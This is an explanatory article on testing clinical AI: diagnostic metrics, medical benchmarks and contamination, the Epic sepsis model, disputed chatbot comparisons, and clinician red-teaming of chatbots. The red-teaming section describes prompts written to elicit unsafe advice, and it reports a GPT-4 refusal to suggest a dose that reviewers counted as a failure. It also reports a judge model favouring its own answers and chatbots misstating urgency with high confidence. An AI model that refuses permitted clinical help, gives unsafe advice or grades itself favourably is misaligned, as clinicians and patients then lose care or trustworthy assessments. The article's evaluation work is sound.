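# Red-teaming and bias testing of clinical AI in real workflows

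## What is tested when a clinical AI system is tested?

A clinical AI system is software that uses machine learning in the care of patients. Some systems estimate risks or read scans. Others draft notes, advise clinicians or answer patients' questions, and the newest operate the health record themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical tools by January 2026 (Handler, *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, 2026). People who build, buy or study these tools measure their accuracy. They also red-team them, which means searching for inputs or conditions that make them fail, and test them for bias, which means worse performance for some groups of patients.

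A clinical AI system includes the model, its settings, its data feeds and the screen on which staff read its output, because changing any of these can change what happens to a patient. To a ward nurse, a model that raises an alert at a 5% risk is a different system from the same model with the threshold at 20%. The system sits within a workflow, which is the sequence of people, records, decisions and time limits that an output must pass through before it affects care.

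### Six kinds of system and how each goes wrong

A risk score estimates the chance of an event from data in the patient's record, such as vital signs and blood results. Hospitals use risk scores to flag inpatients who may deteriorate, and Handler describes one, based on wearable sensors, that predicted deterioration up to 24 hours before the standard alerts. A common problem is false alarms, which make staff slower to respond to later alerts.

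Image-reading AI systems mark suspicious areas on a scan, such as a mammogram. They can miss a tumour, and the miss does more harm if the radiologist examines an unmarked image less carefully.

Note drafters record a consultation and write it up for the clinician to correct and sign. They rely on a large language model (LLM), which learns from text and produces text. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) lists the typical errors: the draft leaves out a relevant negative (for example, that the patient has no chest pain), adds a detail that nothing in the conversation supports, or muddles the order of events. If the clinician signs in a hurry and misses an error, it enters the record.

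Decision support answers clinicians' own questions. The best-known product in the United States is probably OpenEvidence, a search engine and chatbot that summarises medical research. It had 1.12 million verified clinician users by September 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. Failures of decision support typically involve the reader as much as the software. In several studies that Handler cites, clinicians followed wrong AI recommendations even though they could have detected the errors, and made worse decisions than they would have without help. This is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it.

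Patient chatbots answer users with no clinician in between. Since July 2026, users in the United States have been able to connect their medical records to ChatGPT (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). The main concern is under-triage, which means assigning a patient a lower urgency than the case requires. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of true emergencies. The paper's own test, as its title indicates, found that OpenEvidence leaned towards caution.

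Agents click, type and move between applications as a member of staff would. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) gives the example of an MRI scan, for which someone has to find the information an insurer needs in the patient's record and enter it in the insurer's portal. *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026) reports that these three companies and Ambience are applying agents to tasks such as referrals and insurers' prior authorizations. An agent can fill in an order correctly but leave it as an unsigned draft, so the scan never takes place. Patil and colleagues point out that the danger depends on how much a system may do without human action, as well as on the stakes of the task. A clinician can correct a bad draft before signing it, but can't do the same for a message the agent has already sent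 to a patient.

### Counting hits and misses

Testers use a few standard measures for systems that give a yes-or-no answer, and one example can define them. Suppose testers run a risk score on 1,000 ward patients, 50 of whom deteriorate.

| | Deteriorates | Stays stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the system does not flag (855 of 950, or 90%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct (40 of 135, or about 30%). So a nurse who answers every alert finds a deteriorating patient less than one time in three, even though sensitivity and specificity both look high.

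The reason is that PPV depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition at all:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With the numbers in the table, PPV is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.095), or 0.30. If the same software is used on a ward where only 1% of patients deteriorate, and its sensitivity and specificity don't change, PPV drops to about 7%, with 8 true alerts among 107. On a unit where 20% deteriorate, PPV rises to 67%.

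Sensitivity and specificity also change with the alert threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at each threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a random patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

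Calibration is how closely predicted risks match what happens. Among patients with a predicted 20% risk of deterioration, about 20 in 100 should deteriorate. A system can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. If every score were halved, the AUC would stay the same because the order of the patients wouldn't change, but a rule such as "call the doctor above 20%" would miss people it used to catch.

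### MedQA and HealthBench

A drafted note or a chatbot's reply can't be scored by counting correct yes-or-no answers. Language model developers have mostly turned to static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or cases scored by a fixed rule.

MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams, and the score is the percentage answered correctly. *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls it the most widely used benchmark in medicine and says evaluators generally regard a model scoring below 60% as unqualified. Leading models passed that mark long ago. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported in September that OpenEvidence's Darwin model had scored 100%. Darwin was then a research preview, so the product clinicians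 use may not achieve the same score.

Once a model has a perfect score on MedQA, the test cannot show whether another model is better. A perfect score may also reflect contamination. If the questions, or close copies, were in the training text, a model can reproduce the answers without working them out. OpenEvidence's cofounder Daniel Nadler criticized "the obvious data contamination issue" in another group's study that relied on MedQA and HealthBench (Spichak, 2026). The same criticism applies to Darwin's 100% unless OpenEvidence can show that the questions were absent from Darwin's training data.

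OpenAI's HealthBench is closer to how people use chatbots. It contains 5,000 realistic scenarios across 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The model answers in free text, and physicians wrote the roughly 48,000 criteria used to score the answers. For a question about a feverish baby, one criterion might give points for asking the baby's age and another might take points away for suggesting aspirin. An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers, checks each criterion. OpenAI found that its judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. That's a reasonable standard, though it leaves disagreements among physicians unresolved.

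OpenAI has since added HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' uses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 64.7 out of 100 on it after a correction for length. OpenAI makes this correction because a long answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion. It deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its raw score of 68.2 was reduced by about 3.5 points.

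*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, gives Astra a score of 63.4, compared with 60.9 for Claude Fable 5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 58.1 for Claude Fable 5.1, 56.4 for Claude Opus 5 and 52.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself, with another OpenAI model as the judge. It later corrected a misconfigured run, which raised Astra's score by 1.3 points, about a third of its corrected lead over the next-best model listed. Hospitals probably shouldn't give much weight to differences of a point or two between models on this test.

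Astra scored 58.3 on the original HealthBench, compared with 56.5 for the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI thinks that test is approaching a noise ceiling, the point beyond which differences in score reflect inconsistent scoring more than differences in ability. Astra also scored 95.5 on HealthBench Consensus, which keeps only criteria that physicians broadly agreed on, and 36.6 on HealthBench Hard, a selection of difficult cases. The same model can therefore look strong or weak depending on which version of the test is reported. None of these scores is a percentage of safe answers, because a reply can lose points for leaving out something useful and still do no harm.

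### Average accuracy, red-teaming and bias

All the scores so far are averages over cases that somebody chose in advance. An average can hide where the errors fall. Wang and colleagues tested six models on 2,069 open-ended clinical questions in mid-2025 and found a mean score of 57.2%, with performance 13.3% lower in high-risk scenarios. (The top scorer was a product of the lead author's employer, so the ranking deserves some suspicion. The drop in high-risk cases is harder to explain away.)

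The ward example shows how much the results of accuracy testing, red-teaming and bias testing can differ. Suppose the hospital requires a sensitivity of 80%. The risk score catches 40 of the 50 patients who deteriorate, so it passes.

Now split those 50 by language. Forty speak the same language as the staff, and the system catches 36 of them, or 90%. Ten need an interpreter, and it catches 4, or 40%. Perhaps nurses write down fewer complaints from patients they can't easily talk to, which leaves the software less to work with. Whatever the cause, a system that passed on average accuracy has failed on bias. No single case would have revealed this, since each of the six missed patients looks like an ordinary miss. The gap appears only when someone calculates subgroup performance, that is, the same measures separately for each group of patients. (Which measure ought to be equal between groups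 is a dispute of its own.)

Red-teamers testing the same system might instead delete one blood result from the record of a patient in shock and discover that the software treats a missing value as normal, so the patient drops to the lowest risk category. If all 1,000 patients had that result, the fault would not affect the measured sensitivity or the comparison between language groups, but it could still misclassify patients when the laboratory computer goes down.

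A system can also pass red-teaming or a bias test and still fail another test. If the developer repairs the missing-value fault and red-teamers find nothing else, the system could still catch 90% of the patients in one group and 40% in the other. If a new version catches 20 of the 40 patients in the first group and 5 of the 10 in the second, it treats the two groups alike, at 50% each, but is too inaccurate to use.

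Red-teaming results should be read differently from accuracy figures because red-teamers deliberately try to make a system fail. If they succeed in 30 of 100 attempts, that 30% is not an estimate of how often the system fails in ordinary use.

### Where the evidence comes from

Testers can measure accuracy, attack a system or compare groups in several settings, which differ in how close they come to care:

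1. Fixed questions, such as MedQA and HealthBench. They are cheap and anyone can repeat them, but somebody has already gathered the relevant facts and tidied them up.
2. Past records. Testers run the system on patients whose outcomes they know. The data have the gaps and mess of real data. The care is over, though, so nobody can see how staff would have responded to the output.
3. Simulation, with actors, software patients or a mock health record. In HealthRex's *SimEHR* an agent sees only screenshots of a patient's chart and has to find the right tab, notice a result that no one flagged, and sign the order.
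4. A silent trial, in which the system runs on live data while its output stays hidden from those giving care.
5. Live use. Staff or patients see the output and act on it, and researchers compare their decisions, errors or time with usual care. Handler cites a Kenyan project in which a background AI system reviewed urgent care visits and reduced diagnostic and treatment errors across tens of thousands of patients.
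6. Patient outcomes, such as deaths, complications or missed diagnoses. For chatbots that deal directly with patients, Handler found few studies that go this far.

The list isn't strictly a ranking, since a hospital can learn more from a large study of past records than from a live pilot with twelve enthusiastic doctors. But evidence about the model alone differs in kind from evidence about people using it. Patil and colleagues call these model-level and workflow-level evaluation, and argue that institutions and regulators should require both before letting a system act more autonomously. They would also require stronger evidence for riskier uses. Draft letters and visit summaries could go ahead with a clinician's review, whereas autonomous triage or medication dosing would need silent testing, prospective studies and, where feasible, randomised trials.

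For years, most published research on medical language models tested them on fixed questions. The standard count comes from a JAMA review by Bedi and colleagues of 519 studies from 2022 to 2024. Only 5% of the studies, or about 26, used real patient data, according to OpenEvidence's *Systematic Review of 519 Evaluations of LLMs Used in Healthcare*. Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models in Healthcare* describes the remaining data as a mix of exam questions, vignettes (short written patient cases) and questions made up by experts. The reviewers compared testing on hypothetical questions to certifying a car as roadworthy with a multiple-choice questionnaire, Inside Precision Medicine reported. Almost 45% of the studies tested medical knowledge, for example with licensing questions, and another 19.5% tested diagnosis. Fairness and bias got little attention.

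The 5% figure describes research on models that are now several generations old, and it covers only published studies, not private testing by hospitals and companies. A network of Stanford and Harvard researchers still used it when they surveyed the field in January 2026. Patil and colleagues, writing in August 2026, give no new percentage. They say that much of the published work comes from single sites, measures proxies such as user satisfaction, or is funded by the vendor, and that independent prospective studies large enough to be conclusive remain comparatively scarce.

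## Why can a high benchmark score fail to carry over to a clinic?

A benchmark score carries over to a clinic only if the test resembles the work. A test has construct validity when it measures the ability people use it to judge. Licensing exams have a fair amount of construct validity for doctors, because someone who can answer hard questions about kidney failure has usually spent years caring for patients with it. A language model can pass the same exam with none of that experience, so its score is weaker evidence of how it will perform in a clinic.

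### Familiar questions and helpful options

Contamination is hard to rule out for MedQA and HealthBench, because both are public and developers train large models on much of the public web. Deleting exact copies of the questions still leaves reworded versions and forum threads where students argue over the answers.

Public benchmarks partly measure how recent a model is, a reviewer argues in the *Peer Review File* (2026), because newer models have had more chances to absorb the answers. Nature Medicine published the file with a study by Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, who compared general chatbots with specialised clinical ones. OpenEvidence, whose product did badly in that study, has objected strongly to this kind of contamination, but not very consistently. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) reported in July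 that the company would give researchers access only on certain terms, one of which was that they not use multiple-choice benchmarks. Six weeks later, Bruce reported the company's perfect score on MedQA, a multiple-choice benchmark.

The multiple-choice format helps a model even when the question is new, because the right answer is among the options. A test-taker can often find it by elimination, or by picking the option that usually goes with a phrase in the question. Suhana Bedi, who led the JAMA review of 519 studies, tested for this in 2025 in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Bedi's team took MedQA questions and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". A clinician reviewed the altered questions, and the team kept the 68 that still made sense. A model that works through the case should reject each wrong option and pick the new one. All six models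 scored lower than on the original questions. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, 16 for o3-mini and 38 for Llama 3.3 70B.

The drop doesn't prove that the models had memorised anything. People also find "none of the others" harder, because they have to rule out every alternative instead of recognising a good one. The two models that lost least were the only two that reason step by step before answering. Most leading models now do that, so the 38-point loss is probably a poor guide to current systems.

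A second way to remove the help is to take away the answer options. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about patients' discharge summaries, has both multiple-choice and open-ended formats. On questions about the content of the notes, all 23 models scored lower when they had to write the answer than when they could choose it.

### Cases with the facts already picked out

An exam question on appendicitis gives the temperature, the white cell count and the movement of the pain from the navel to the right side. In a clinic, the patient may say only that his stomach hurts, and someone has to think to ask whether the pain has moved. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models that looked competent on fixed exams often failed at taking a history, reasoning in steps as information came in, and following diagnostic guidelines.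 An exam score can't reveal any of these failures because the question writer has already done those steps.

### Rarer disease, different patients

Developers often build a test set with about as many ill people as healthy ones because that mix yields the most information per case, but few clinics see such a mix. Suppose a system has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and half of the 1,000 people in the test set are ill. The system flags 450 of the 500 ill people and 50 of the 500 healthy ones. Of its 500 alerts, 450 are correct, so its positive predictive value (PPV) is 90%.

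Among 1,000 patients at a screening clinic where 2% are ill, the same system flags 18 of the 20 who are ill and 98 of the 980 who are healthy. Only 18 of the 116 alerts are right, so PPV drops to about 15.5% even though the error rates are the same.

Sensitivity and specificity also tend to change. A test set may compare patients who have advanced disease with people who are completely healthy, while a clinic sees patients with early disease and many with other conditions that resemble it. Hospitals also differ in how often they take measurements and what they record. The history of one sepsis alert shows how much these differences can matter.

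### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites an estimate that each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells health record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis from their records, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

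In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known outside test of Epic's sepsis model. They tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients, with sepsis in about 7% of the hospitalizations. They found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) yet raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations. Only about one in eight of the flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis. Alerts are meant to catch patients with sepsis whom clinicians have not promptly treated with antibiotics, and the model identified only 183 such patients.

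Michigan's result fell between the extremes. Outside evaluations of this first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). One likely cause was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so in past records the model appears to predict sepsis when it is partly detecting the doctor's suspicion. On a ward, an alert that comes after the antibiotics is too late to help.

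Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals tune on their own past patients. Wong's group and others tested it on live data from 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and reported AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Epic's own figures were 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the vendor's claim held up. The new version beat the old one at every site and every threshold. When it correctly flagged sepsis, its score typically crossed the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting it, such as ordering a blood culture. The 2021 study is therefore out of date as evidence against the current product, though more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

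The sites still differed considerably. To compare them, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | Score needed for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

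The model raised far fewer false alarms at MetroHealth than at Michigan, so a MetroHealth alert was more likely to be right. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth, which by itself would have made alerts there less likely to be right. Thresholds don't carry over between hospitals either. With Emory's cut-off of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and perhaps far fewer.

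### Missing results and unusable images

The sepsis rates in the table leave some patients out. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count has come back, because those scores vary too much. Patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then had no usable score, so Wong and colleagues excluded them. They made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. Counting them as missed cases lowers Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%. Many of these patients were probably visibly ill on arrival, so the missing alert may have done them little harm, but the lower figure is closer to what clinicians will see in the emergency department.

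Images can also go missing because the system rejects them. Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes, had done about as well as specialists on stored images, with an accuracy above 90%. In a study published in 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google watched nurses use it in 11 clinics in Thailand. The nurses often took photographs in rooms they couldn't darken properly, and the system's designers had set it to reject poor images rather than guess. It rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%.

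A patient whose image the system rejected had to see a specialist on another day, sometimes after a nurse had looked at the photograph and thought it was fine. The clinics also had to send each image over the internet for analysis, and one nurse described getting through only ten patients in the first two hours because the connection was slow. Rejecting blurred images is defensible and may well have prevented some wrong results. But accuracy on stored images doesn't measure how many patients will leave without a result, particularly if the researchers removed the bad photographs before testing.

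### What the score counts

A benchmark score can be correct without measuring what matters in a clinic. Epic's second sepsis model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Evaluators usually take the highest score before sepsis begins and test how well it separates patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. Tuttle and colleagues did this for 31,951 hospitalizations and got an AUC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%. When they counted every prediction separately for the same model and patients, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%.

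The per-patient figure measures whether the system flags the right people at some point during their stay. A nurse who gets an alert at 3 a.m. needs to know whether that particular alert means trouble soon, and the per-prediction figure is closer to measuring this. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to check between 24 and 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours. Hospitals can reduce this work by silencing repeat alerts for, say, eight hours, which is one reason not to rely on the lower figures alone.

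A total score for written answers can hide failures on critical criteria by combining them with minor ones. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) tested three leading models on five cases chosen for their difficulty, using 184 scoring criteria weighted from 1 (minor) to 5 (critical). The models met 80% to 90% of the minor criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. Of the 108 critical criteria, 55 were not met by any model. Five difficult cases can't establish how often models fail in general, but they do show that a respectable total can come largely from the easy points.

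An answer may also need to be more than correct to be useful. Unell and colleagues studied a language model inside the health record of an academic medical centre, where staff could mark each answer with a thumbs up or down. They tried to predict, before the model responded, which answers staff would reject. Their predictor reached an AUC of 0.62 using the question alone, and 0.72 when they added the type of clinician, the department and which of two models would answer. So an answer that satisfies one department may get a thumbs down in another. But staff rated under 2% of the 74,729 interactions, and those who gave ratings may not be typical. A thumbs down can also mean that a correct answer was too long.

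### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are still useful. A bad result is informative, because a model that can't answer a question with all the facts laid out is unlikely to do better when it has to find them. A hospital can also rerun a fixed test the day a vendor updates its model, while the results of a randomised trial may cover software that nobody uses any more. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford hospitalist who builds such tests, told Palmer that benchmarks aren't the final answer but can more or less keep pace with the technology. He said the alternative is releasing these tools "with just a guess and a vibe and a heuristic."

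Benchmarks also tend to rank models sensibly even when they overstate how good the models are. In *EHRNote-ChatQA*, scores on the multiple-choice and written versions of the content questions had a correlation of 0.95 across the 23 models. The models scored lower without answer options, but the strong ones stayed ahead. This is good evidence that the multiple-choice format can weed out weak models. The format is less useful to a hospital choosing between two of the best, because the correlation across a wide range of ability can be very high even when the top few models rank differently in the two formats.

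An obvious improvement is to use questions that clinicians have really asked. Two teams did that in 2026 and reached opposite conclusions.

### Two tests on real queries, two winners

In June, Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone published a comparison in Nature Medicine of three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and two specialised tools (OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI). They also included Google's AI search summaries. Their first draft relied on two benchmarks, MedQA and HealthBench. Reviewers objected that both might have been in the models' training data, so the team added 100 real queries that had never been public. On a scale from 1 to 4, physicians gave the general models averages of 3.52 to 3.62, Google's search summaries 3.27, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17.

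Later that month, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported the reverse in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Their main measure was the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25, Claude and Gemini scored close to zero, and GPT-5.5 scored −21. OpenEvidence also led on the other four qualities they measured.

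| | NYU Langone | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 100, from NYU's internal version of GPT | 620, from OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12 physicians | 149 physicians, each grading questions in their own specialty |
| Method | Each answer scored alone | Two answers side by side |
| Qualities graded | Correctness, completeness, safety, clarity | Accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability, completeness |
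| Access to OpenEvidence | Website, by hand | Direct software connection |

Both studies have awkward ties to OpenEvidence. The company says the NYU group had asked to use its software in an in-house clinical AI, and that the paper appeared after it refused. The NYU authors told Spichak that they had disclosed their relevant interests, and they had submitted the paper in December 2025. Feng and the other authors, who work at the University of California, San Francisco, Harvard, Stanford and elsewhere, have no affiliation with OpenEvidence. But according to Palmer, the company approached them three days after the NYU paper came out. It supplied the queries, emailed the survey and paid the graders. Feng fixed the statistical plan in advance and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. These steps guard against favouritism in the analysis, but they don't prevent the company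 from supplying questions that suit its own system.

Each team's questions probably did suit the kind of tool they came from. Clinicians use different tools for different jobs, and each team sampled from a tool on one side of the comparison. *what did they actually measure?* (galsapir, 2026) points out that the only published NYU query is a request for a patient-friendly list of warning signs for back pain. A general chatbot is good at that, and few people would open a medical reference tool for it. Feng and colleagues excluded documentation, translation and summarising, so such a request might never have entered their sample. Their sample leaned towards looking things up, such as whether oral fluconazole is safe in pregnancy. Eric Oermann, the senior author at NYU, suggested to Palmer that length mattered, since NYU's queries were short and OpenEvidence's were far longer. Length seems doubtful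 as a main cause, because the 20 sample questions that Feng's team published are all a single sentence or less.

Each team also graded something its winner does well. The NYU physicians scored clarity, which was OpenEvidence's worst result at 2.84, but not citations. Feng's graders rated source quality, where OpenEvidence had its biggest lead in the main analysis, but not clarity. The graders in that analysis saw only the text of the answers, without the citations, so they couldn't have checked the sources. Style alone probably doesn't explain OpenEvidence's NYU result. In the *Peer Review File*, the NYU team sorted graders' comments on low-scoring answers and found 12 that described a safety-critical omission by OpenEvidence, compared with 2 to 4 for each general model. This is weak evidence, because comments were optional and the team created the categories afterwards.

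There are reasons to doubt both panels of graders. The NYU team had only 12 graders, and its head-to-head comparisons used the 74 questions that all six systems answered. Feng's survey went to 12,000 physicians, and 149 finished it. About half of those 149 had OpenEvidence accounts. Both users and non-users preferred OpenEvidence, but users did so more strongly, by 34 points on accuracy compared with 23 among non-users. In both studies, physicians who graded the same answers often disagreed. On scales where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, NYU's graders scored 0.10 to 0.20, and Feng's scored 0.23 to 0.38 on four qualities and 0.09 on verifiability.

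The teams also disagreed when both used questions from HealthBench. The general models won in the NYU study, while OpenEvidence won in Feng's, though by a smaller margin than on its own users' queries. Different sources of questions can't explain this disagreement. NYU had three language models score the HealthBench answers against fixed criteria, whereas Feng's physicians chose the better of two answers. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers as a judge, and that the combined ranking of three LLM judges had almost no correlation with the physicians' ranking. Yet those judges still generally put OpenEvidence first. The disagreement may instead come from the fixed criteria or from OpenEvidence itself, which the NYU team had queried months earlier and through its website. Scoring one set of answers by both methods would help to separate these explanations.

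A third comparison used more than 1,000 questions from real requests for specialist advice and counted severe, potentially harmful errors rather than graders' preferences. Palmer reports that four specialised tools made such errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases and general models in 8.9% to 24.6%. That supports Feng's ranking, at least for safety on this kind of question, but doesn't show which tool is better at other tasks, such as writing a handout on back pain. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at a research and education centre and took no part in the NYU study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up drug doses and a general model for a second opinion on tricky cases.

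## How do clinicians red-team a system?

In expert red-teaming, clinicians write cases to make the system fail, whereas most of the tests so far used questions gathered to measure how good a system is. Clinicians know which errors hurt patients and can spot a dangerous answer that an engineer would find convincing.

### Honest users and attackers

Red-teaming began in Cold War military exercises, in which a "red team" played the enemy, and cybersecurity testers adopted it later. People might also try to misuse some clinical tools. For example, a patient might try to talk a chatbot into supporting an opioid prescription, or a stranger might try to extract somebody's records. But most users of clinical AI are staff and patients who want good care, and they can get a harmful answer without trying to.

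*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop at the 2024 Machine Learning for Healthcare conference that looked for this second kind of failure. The organisers told participants to write as well-meaning clinicians. One prompt left out a number, as questions often do. It asked which of two patients should have priority for a liver transplant, but gave a MELD score, which measures the severity of liver disease, for only one of them. A Llama model assumed that the other patient's score was lower and used that to justify its choice.

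For most clinical tools, ordinary failures matter more than attacks. Ordinary failures can happen on any shift, and a tired doctor who doesn't know that a chatbot's advice is bad may follow it. Someone who tricks the chatbot into giving bad advice already knows not to trust it. Attacks deserve more attention when a system can send records or place orders by itself.

### From intended use to retest

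Suppose a children's hospital wants to red-team a chatbot that advises parents whether a feverish baby needs to see a doctor. The team first writes down who will use the chatbot, for what, and which harms they fear. The worst is probably telling the parents of a six-week-old with a serious infection to wait until morning. Sending hundreds of healthy toddlers to the emergency department is a lesser harm. Trabilsy, Prabha and colleagues (2025), in *The PIEE Cycle*, advise testers to also list the system's known defences and weaknesses.

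Unless a system's intended use is stated, reviewers can't always tell whether a reply is a failure. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) marked GPT-4 down for refusing to suggest a dose of mirtazapine, an antidepressant, for a 92-year-old woman, but the same refusal might be right in a chatbot for the public.

Next the hospital recruits its testers. Paediatric nurses and doctors know which babies look well and then deteriorate, engineers know where software tends to break, and parents know how other parents write in the middle of the night. The two published exercises described below brought together clinicians and technical people, but neither report lists patients among the testers, which is a serious gap if the system is a chatbot for patients.

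The cases should come from real work. At the 2024 workshop, a clinician in each group described their workflow, and the group then looked for tasks a language model might take over. For the fever chatbot, a realistic message might be "he was really hot last night, gave him something, 37.4 now, is that ok". The message leaves out the baby's age, which is the most important fact, and the medicine may be hiding the fever.

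Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the team runs each case several times, always in a new conversation. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem. That chance falls to 33% with five runs and 11% with ten.

Reviewers then label each failure by type and severity. Chang and colleagues used four types: unsafe advice, breaches of privacy, hallucinations (which for them included any factual error) and bias. Severity needs its own scale because a wrong journal reference and a tenfold overdose are both factual errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer chatbots on respiratory questions and counted severe under-triage separately. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 7 of 150 cases (2 severely), while Grok 4.1 under-triaged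 20 (8 severely).

A model's confidence is a poor guide to which answers need checking. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and rated their confidence as high every time.

At least two clinicians who didn't write the case should grade each answer, with a third to settle disagreements. They should judge what the system advised separately from whether that advice was acceptable. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a physician re-examined 15 contested triage answers that two LLM judges had already graded. In all 15, the physician agreed with at least one judge about what the model had recommended. But the physician's own view of the right urgency fell within the range the test accepted in only 6, so much of the apparent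 disagreement about the model was really about how urgent the cases were.

After the developer makes repairs, the team reruns both the cases that failed and the ones that passed, because a repair can break something that used to work. The team should also write new cases that test for the same weakness, because a repair may correct the original failures without fixing the underlying fault.

### The Stanford-led exercise

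Chang and colleagues ran an early Stanford-led exercise of this kind. Eighty clinicians, students and technical professionals wrote 376 prompts based on clinical tasks such as planning treatment, summarising notes and answering patients. The team ran every prompt on three versions of ChatGPT and later on GPT-4o, for a total of 1,504 responses. Six medically trained reviewers found 303 of these responses (20.1%) inappropriate.

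| Model | Inappropriate responses (of 376) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97 | 25.8% |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 16.5% |
| GPT-4 with internet access | 67 | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 20.4% |

About half of the inappropriate responses contained hallucinations and a third contained bias. Some errors were obvious. Asked for the due date of a patient whose last period began on 1 September, GPT-3.5 described adding 280 days but gave 30 November instead of early June. Other errors took reviewers a long time to catch, such as citations of real articles that were unrelated to the claim. Failures were also common when testers raised a sensitive topic indirectly and worded the prompt as if the model would comply.

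Newer models have replaced all four, so these percentages are little guide to what a hospital can buy today. Like any red-teaming result, they also don't estimate how often ChatGPT failed in ordinary use. The finding most likely to last is that for 81 prompts (21.5%), GPT-3.5 answered acceptably and at least one newer version did not. Some of those 81 differences may be due to chance, because the team collected only one response per prompt from each version. Even so, a hospital can't assume that an upgrade keeps everything that worked before.

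### The 2024 workshop and the PIEE cycle

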